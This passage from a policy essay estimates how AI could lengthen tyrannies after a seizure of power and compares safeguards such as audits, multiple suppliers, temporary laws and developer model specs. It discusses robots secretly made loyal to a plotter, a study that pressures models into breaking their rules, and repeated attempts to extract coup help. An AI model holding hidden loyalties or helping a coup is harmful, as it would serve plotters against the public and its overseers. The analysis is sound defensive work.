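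The problem is deciding what counts towards the bound. If it covers all of history, and past tyrannies have already used up 990 of the 1,000 years, a new regime counts as ten years of harm whether it lasts for fifteen years or ten thousand. We would then have to study past tyrannies, such as those of Roman emperors, to find out whether permanence matters. Wilkinson raises a general version of this objection, in which the right choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. We could avoid it by counting only future harm, but then two 1,000-year regimes would be twice as bad as one if we judged them separately, and no worse than one if we judged them together.

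The other way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This barely affects the main example, where the chance of a 10,000-year regime is 0.1% overall and 5% once a seizure has succeeded. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would still have to take both of these seriously, and would drop only the trillion-year regime.

Thresholds do cause trouble when we apply them to one person's actions. Suppose ten million people could each lower the chance of a 10,000-year regime by one in ten billion. Together they would remove the whole 0.1% risk, but if each of them ignored such a small effect, nobody would act. The risk can also be divided into a thousand possible plots, each with a one in a million chance. It therefore seems better to apply any threshold to the total danger, or to the combined effect of everyone's efforts, than to each person's share. Wilkinson makes a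 related point, that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, in reply to the argument that nobody lives long enough for unlikely gambles to pay off.

A sharp probability threshold is also odd in itself. If it were one in a million, we would ignore a 10,000-year tyranny with a probability just below that but still count a one-day tyranny with a probability just above it.

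I don't think we have to settle this dispute to worry about regimes that last for centuries or even 10,000 years, provided their chances are anywhere near those in the main example. But two calculations can give the same multiplier and deserve very different amounts of trust. If one seizure in 2,000 led to a million-year regime, instead of one in 20 leading to a 10,000-year regime, the multiplier would still be about 34, but the overall chance of a million-year regime would be only one in 100,000. Anyone who reports a multiplier should therefore also report the probability it depends on.

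### Which regime would prove worse?

Even if we knew that a regime would shape the next 10,000 years, we might not know whether it would make them worse. A brutal dictatorship could frighten its neighbours into building much better constitutions. A free society could develop a weapon that destroys it, or drift into a cruelty that its citizens fail to notice. Philosophers call our inability to weigh such distant consequences "cluelessness". Tarsney quotes G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no one who acts rationally would rely on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead.

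Some of our ignorance about a coup's effects doesn't change its expected harm. A coup changes who is born, and one of those people might become a great scientist or a mass murderer. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so these possibilities cancel out. Cluelessness is a more serious problem when we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no good way to weigh them.

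In that case, we may be unable to give a single probability. Suppose the best we can say is that a ruler has between a 30% and a 60% chance of being better than the alternative, and would make each year either one unit better or one unit worse. The expected result is then somewhere between a loss of 0.4 units a year and a gain of 0.2. Over 15 years, that range becomes a loss of 6 units to a gain of 3, and over 10,000 years, a loss of 4,000 to a gain of 2,000. A longer duration raises the stakes but doesn't help us determine whether to expect a loss or a gain.

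Tarsney considers the related possibility that civilisations wander between good and bad political systems, so that ensuring a civilisation survives has almost no expected value. The reply is that good and bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a fair answer for someone willing to use precise probabilities. It doesn't help someone whose range of estimates includes both gains and losses, because that person never claimed that the gains and losses balance.

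A better answer is that some comparisons are much easier to judge than others. We might have no idea whether the world would be better in 10,000 years under one autocrat or another. We have more to go on when comparing an unaccountable ruler with a free society that can notice and correct its mistakes, because the free society's advantage doesn't depend on our predicting those mistakes. MacAskill also judges, in the Forethought essay, that the lasting effects of a dictatorship would probably be particularly bad.

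A free society can correct itself, which makes it more likely that permanent dictatorship is worse than freedom, but we can't infer from this how much worse it would be in the ninetieth century. The harm in the first few decades is far easier to foresee. Someone who takes cluelessness seriously might count the harm only for as long as they can say something useful about it, which would be a few centuries at most, and treat the rest as unknown.

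### A version without cosmic numbers

A few centuries are enough for a more modest argument. Suppose AI gives each successful seizure a 20% chance of producing a regime that lasts 200 years, while the rest last 15 years on average as before. The mean duration is

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 200 = 52 years

The duration multiplier is 52/15, or about 3.5. With a 2% chance of a seizure and 100,000 excess deaths a year, expected harm rises from 30,000 deaths to 104,000. A 200-year regime has a 0.4% chance of occurring and accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

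This version doesn't require anything as strange as a permanent regime. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for more than 250 years without computers. To last 200 years on average, a regime would have to remove a little over 90% of the yearly risk of falling that ordinary dictatorships face. To last 10,000 years, it would have to remove more than 99.8%. The 20% chance is still an assumption, and the published estimates don't help us choose it, because they concern much more extreme outcomes. If the chance were only 5%, the multiplier would be 1.6.

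Fanaticism is no longer a problem, since 0.4% isn't a tiny chance and 200 years isn't a vast duration. Cluelessness is a smaller problem, because we can say much more about the next two centuries than about the next hundred centuries. The other objections still apply, and some matter a good deal. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Change to the modest version | Duration multiplier |
|---|---|
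| None | 3.5 |
| Civilisation has a 20% chance of collapsing each century | 3.0 |
| Civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing each century | 2.2 |
| Ordinary dictatorships last 25 years | 2.4 |
| A free society would have had a 1% yearly chance of falling to an equally bad regime | 2.0 |
| We discount all harm at 3% a year | 1.4 |
| The harm falls by 5% every year towards zero | 1.2 |

Extinction hardly weakens the argument unless it is very likely, because most of the harm comes before it would probably happen. Discounting future harm, or assuming that harm fades over time, weakens the argument much more, since either can make a regime's second century count for almost nothing. But a 3% discount rate is hard to defend for deaths and lost liberty. At 0.5%, which is close to the rates that don't account for growing wealth, the multiplier is 2.6.

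The possibility of good rulers affects the modest version of the argument in the same way as the original. But if seizures do some harm on average, a 2% chance of one under these assumptions is about as bad as a 7% chance would have been when regimes lasted 15 years.

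## What does the argument imply for choosing safeguards?

If a successful seizure of power could do several times as much harm as it used to, preventing one is worth several times as much effort. The same reasoning supports measures that would do nothing to prevent a seizure but make it harder for the new rulers to stay in power forever.

### Three ways to reduce the harm

A safeguard can make seizures less likely to succeed, make it harder for new rulers to entrench themselves, or leave people some way to remove entrenched rulers. The table compares these aims using the main example, in which there is a 2% chance of a successful seizure and 5% of successful seizures lead to 10,000-year regimes.

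| What the safeguard achieves | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|
| Halves the chance of a successful seizure | 50% |
| Halves the share of seizures that lead to entrenchment | 49% |
| Gives people a 0.1% chance of removing an entrenched regime every year it lasts | 88% |
| Gives people a 1% chance of removing it each year, but only for the first 20 years | 18% |

Very long regimes account for nearly all the expected harm, so halving the chance of a seizure prevents almost the same amount of harm as halving the chance of entrenchment. The choice between them therefore depends on cost and feasibility. If the same money could reduce the chance of a seizure by a tenth or the chance of entrenchment by a third, the first would remove 10% of the expected harm and the second 32%. Further reductions in either chance probably get more expensive, so it makes sense to do some of both.

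People who doubt the case for very long regimes should favour preventing seizures. In the modest version of the argument, where one seizure in five leads to a 200-year regime, halving the chance of entrenchment reduces expected harm by only 36%. In the main example with a 3% discount rate, the same change reduces it by about 5%.

Preserving a way to reverse a power grab looks extremely valuable, but only if it lasts. A tiny chance of removal that lasts for thousands of years does far more good than a larger one that the rulers eliminate within two decades. Eliminating any such chance would be one of their first priorities.

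### The case for preventing seizures first

Preventing a seizure of power also prevents the entrenchment that could follow. It avoids the killing that often accompanies consolidation and the harm done by dictatorships that last only a decade, so it would be valuable even if AI couldn't make regimes permanent.

Preventing a seizure of power also has more allies than reversing one. Before a seizure, courts, legislators, companies and most powerful people have reasons to defend the existing limits on power. Afterwards, whoever seized power may control all of these institutions. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in positions of authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

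Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to supervise the leading AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill adds that AI should have to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that security should be tight enough to limit even senior executives' access.

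An army of robots that obeyed the law rather than their commander would be a strong defence against a coup attempt like Hitler's in 1923, which was plainly illegal. It might have done little in 1933, when his rise was largely lawful. A designer could instead make AI loyal to deeper constitutional principles, but someone would then have to decide what those principles were and how the AI should apply them to a new law.

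The benefit of having several suppliers depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Suppose three companies each supply a third of a country's military robots, and each has an independent 10% chance of having secretly made its robots loyal to the same plotter. The plotter's chance of success is 0.1% if all three are needed and 2.8% if two are enough. But if one is enough, it is 27%, much worse than the 10% chance with a single supplier. The last case is plausible, because 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Having several suppliers also wouldn't protect against a president whom all of their robots were openly built to obey.

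Wider access to advanced AI would also help. A legislature with AI as capable as the president's could check the government's claims and might notice a plot in time to stop it. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise with trusted bodies such as Congress and independent auditors. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI, the AI company he leads, would resist the consolidation of power in the hands of the few, and wrote that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions about AI by themselves. This is a useful standard to hold OpenAI to, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to enforce it.

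### Safeguards that could survive a seizure

Preventing future seizures does not help people whose rulers already have unchecked power. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Some of their governments could use AI to entrench themselves without taking more power. Prevention might also fail in democracies.

Rulers can dismantle anything they control, so a safeguard that still works after a seizure of power has to rely on something outside their control. Forethought suggests developing tools for communication and planning that are hard to censor even with advanced AI, so that people can keep organising. It also suggests that the United States not build huge data centres in autocratic countries.

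Foreign suppliers could also have considerable influence. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the supply chain for advanced computer chips. Because chip factories and their equipment take a long time to build, Forethought expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress. They could refuse to supply a government that had taken power in a coup. This influence would probably fade as the regime learned to make its own chips, so it resembles the last row of the table more than the row above. Other countries could use it best during consolidation, before the regime was secure.

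Other measures would stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever first built an economy in space could outgrow everyone else without fighting them. Forethought therefore suggests delaying large claims on space resources, perhaps through an agreement that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. This would hardly affect the chance of a coup, but it would make it harder for a dictator to escape foreign competition. An agreement might be easier to reach now, while few governments expect to need those resources soon.

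Forethought warns that it has not examined these ideas deeply, and that many could be misguided or even harmful. The evidence that rulers try to remove threats to their power is much stronger than the evidence that any particular safeguard would stop them.

### The value of being able to change course

Irreversible decisions may deserve extra caution even after we account for how long their effects last. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained in 1974 that if we expect to learn more later, keeping our options open lets us use what we learn. A country that is unsure whether to flood a valley for a reservoir can preserve it and still flood it in twenty years, but it can't get the old valley back after flooding it.

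Suppose a country is thinking of giving a single council full control over advanced AI. There is a 60% chance that the council would make each year one unit better and a 40% chance that it would make each year one unit worse. After ten years, everyone will know which. Over a century, a permanent council has an expected value of

(0.6 − 0.4) × 100 = 20 units

If the country instead waits ten years, perhaps watching others try the idea, it can then choose to create the council only if it has learned that the council would be good. It gains nothing in the first decade and expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 units after that. Waiting is worth 34 units more than creating a permanent council now, even though the council would probably be good.

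A ten-year trial would be slightly better still, at 2 + 54 = 56 units, if the country could really end it. The trial council lasts 64 years on average, because it has a 60% chance of lasting the whole century and a 40% chance of lasting ten years. A council that lasted 64 years whether it was good or bad would be worth only about 13 units. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to remove a bad council rather than from the shorter average duration.

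We should not count this benefit twice. The earlier example in which bad rulers stayed for 1,000 years and good ones left after 20 already included the harm of being unable to remove bad rulers. An extra penalty for irreversibility makes sense only in simpler calculations that multiply average harm by average duration.

The option to reverse a decision is also of little use if people never learn that it was a mistake, or can't act when they do. A regime could hide the mistake by controlling the news, or use loyal robots to stop people from reversing it.

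Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose only a permanent council could prevent a disaster during the first decade, and the disaster would cause a loss of 100 units and end any chance of benefiting from a council later. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of disaster was below about 22%. That threshold is high, but some people think the risk from uncontrolled AI is higher. If a temporary council could prevent the disaster equally well, a permanent one would be unnecessary.

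### Laws that expire

Forethought proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" because AI could make it possible to enforce an agreement forever. New major laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renewed them. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since AI might fit a great deal of political and technological change into a few years.

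The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The same approach might suit an international AI project, whose members would choose its rules before they knew what it could do.

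An expiry date helps in a working democracy because the law lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. But a ruler who controls the vote can renew any law. The 1933 act that let Hitler legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Reichstag contained only his supporters, and it renewed the act. Temporary commitments are therefore a weak defence against someone who has already consolidated power, and are mainly useful for avoiding locked-in mistakes and denying would-be rulers a permanent grant of power to exploit.

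### What developers tell their AI to do

AI companies are already writing rules that could affect a power grab. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, commits it to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used. OpenAI also says that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes, all of which a dictator would need help with.

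The same document tells models to avoid irreversible side effects and to prefer actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this preference as a consideration to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. Giving one official sole command of a robot army would be far harder to undo than deleting emails, so the same principle would support much greater caution about helping anyone do it.

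In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

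Rules like these protect the public better from OpenAI's customers than from OpenAI itself. Under the 2025 version, users, outside developers and OpenAI's own messages to a model can't override the most basic rules. But OpenAI writes the rules, and could train a new model on different ones. OpenAI says that the models it deploys publicly should follow the rules, but that models without these restrictions can be very useful for safety testing. Davidson and colleagues worry most about secret loyalties introduced by the leaders of AI projects, who might be able to use such models. Independent audits of a company's internal systems would reduce that danger more than a public document can.

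The 2025 rules also tell models not to act as enforcers of the law or report wrongdoing on their own initiative. A model could therefore refuse to help with a coup but not warn anyone about it. OpenAI monitors for misuse and may refer imminent threats of serious violence to the police after human review, but this only works if the reviewers aren't part of the plot. The restriction is reasonable, because an AI that acted against anyone it suspected of treason could do great damage when it was wrong.

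Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to put models in situations designed to make them break those rules. The violation rate fell from 15% for Sonnet 4 to 2% for Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies have since released stronger models, and these rates cover all kinds of rules, so they are weak evidence about coups in particular.

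Even if an AI broke its rules in only 2% of attempts, a persistent plotter would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. One success might be enough to get a dangerous piece of advice, but a robot army would have to break its rules at every step of a coup, so the plotter would need a trick that worked every time. Such rules therefore probably protect better against coups that need AI to cooperate for a long time than against those that need it to cooperate once.

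### What safeguards could cost

Sharing advanced AI more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. The main example gives a rough idea of how much extra danger would be acceptable. The expected time under seized regimes is 0.02 × 514 ≈ 10.3 years, so halving the chance of a seizure would avoid about 5.1 of those years. If extinction would eliminate 10,000 years of civilisation, and losing a year of civilisation is as bad as spending a year under the regime, then raising the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, would cancel almost all of the benefit.

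This is a strong reason to be selective about access. Giving a legislature and a few auditors the most capable systems would bring much of the political benefit of giving them to everyone, and would add far less risk. Some safeguards avoid this trade-off. 80,000 Hours points out that auditing an AI's goals makes it harder for humans or AI systems to tamper with those goals, which reduces the risk of both a human power grab and an AI takeover.

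Competition between developers creates a similar problem. A single project with a large lead could slow down to work on safety, but it could also become a single ruler. Forethought's preferred compromises are a leading country with power divided among several companies, a coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. It also argues that the leader should promise to share the benefits, because 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it. Rivals who believed the promise would have less reason to race, but it would be hard to believe if the leader would soon be too powerful for anyone to punish for breaking it.

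A safeguard against a power grab by one group can help another group seize power. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which might prevent a coup by a chief executive but make one easier for officials. In nonplus's estimates, routes to extreme power that involve only the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. If oversight halved that risk but made all the other routes about 27% more likely, the total risk would stay about the same. Dividing oversight among the legislature, the courts and independent auditors should reduce this problem, because no single official would gain much power from it.

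Talking about the danger might also increase it, by giving ambitious people ideas or convincing rivals that they should seize power before someone else does. 80,000 Hours recommends prioritizing work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed studies of how a small group could take control. But complete silence would probably be worse, because legislators are unlikely to fund safeguards against a danger that nobody has explained to them.

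Using AI to protect democracy is also a kind of entrenchment. Suppose a country has AI systems that refuse to help anyone suspend elections. If the arrangement is permanent, there might be a 10% chance that it contains a serious flaw that nobody can fix. If it needs renewal every 20 years, people can fix the flaws, but each renewal might carry a 1% chance that a would-be dictator gets the protection removed. The cumulative risk is about 10% after two centuries and about 39% after a thousand years.

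A country could reduce both risks by making each term twice as long as the last. It would then need to renew the protection only eight times in 10,000 years, with a total risk of about 8%. Four of those renewals would come in the first three centuries, when people would still have the most to learn about living with such systems. This approach applies MacAskill's idea of escape velocity to a democracy, and it has the same weakness, because a flaw that nobody noticed in the early terms could last for thousands of years.
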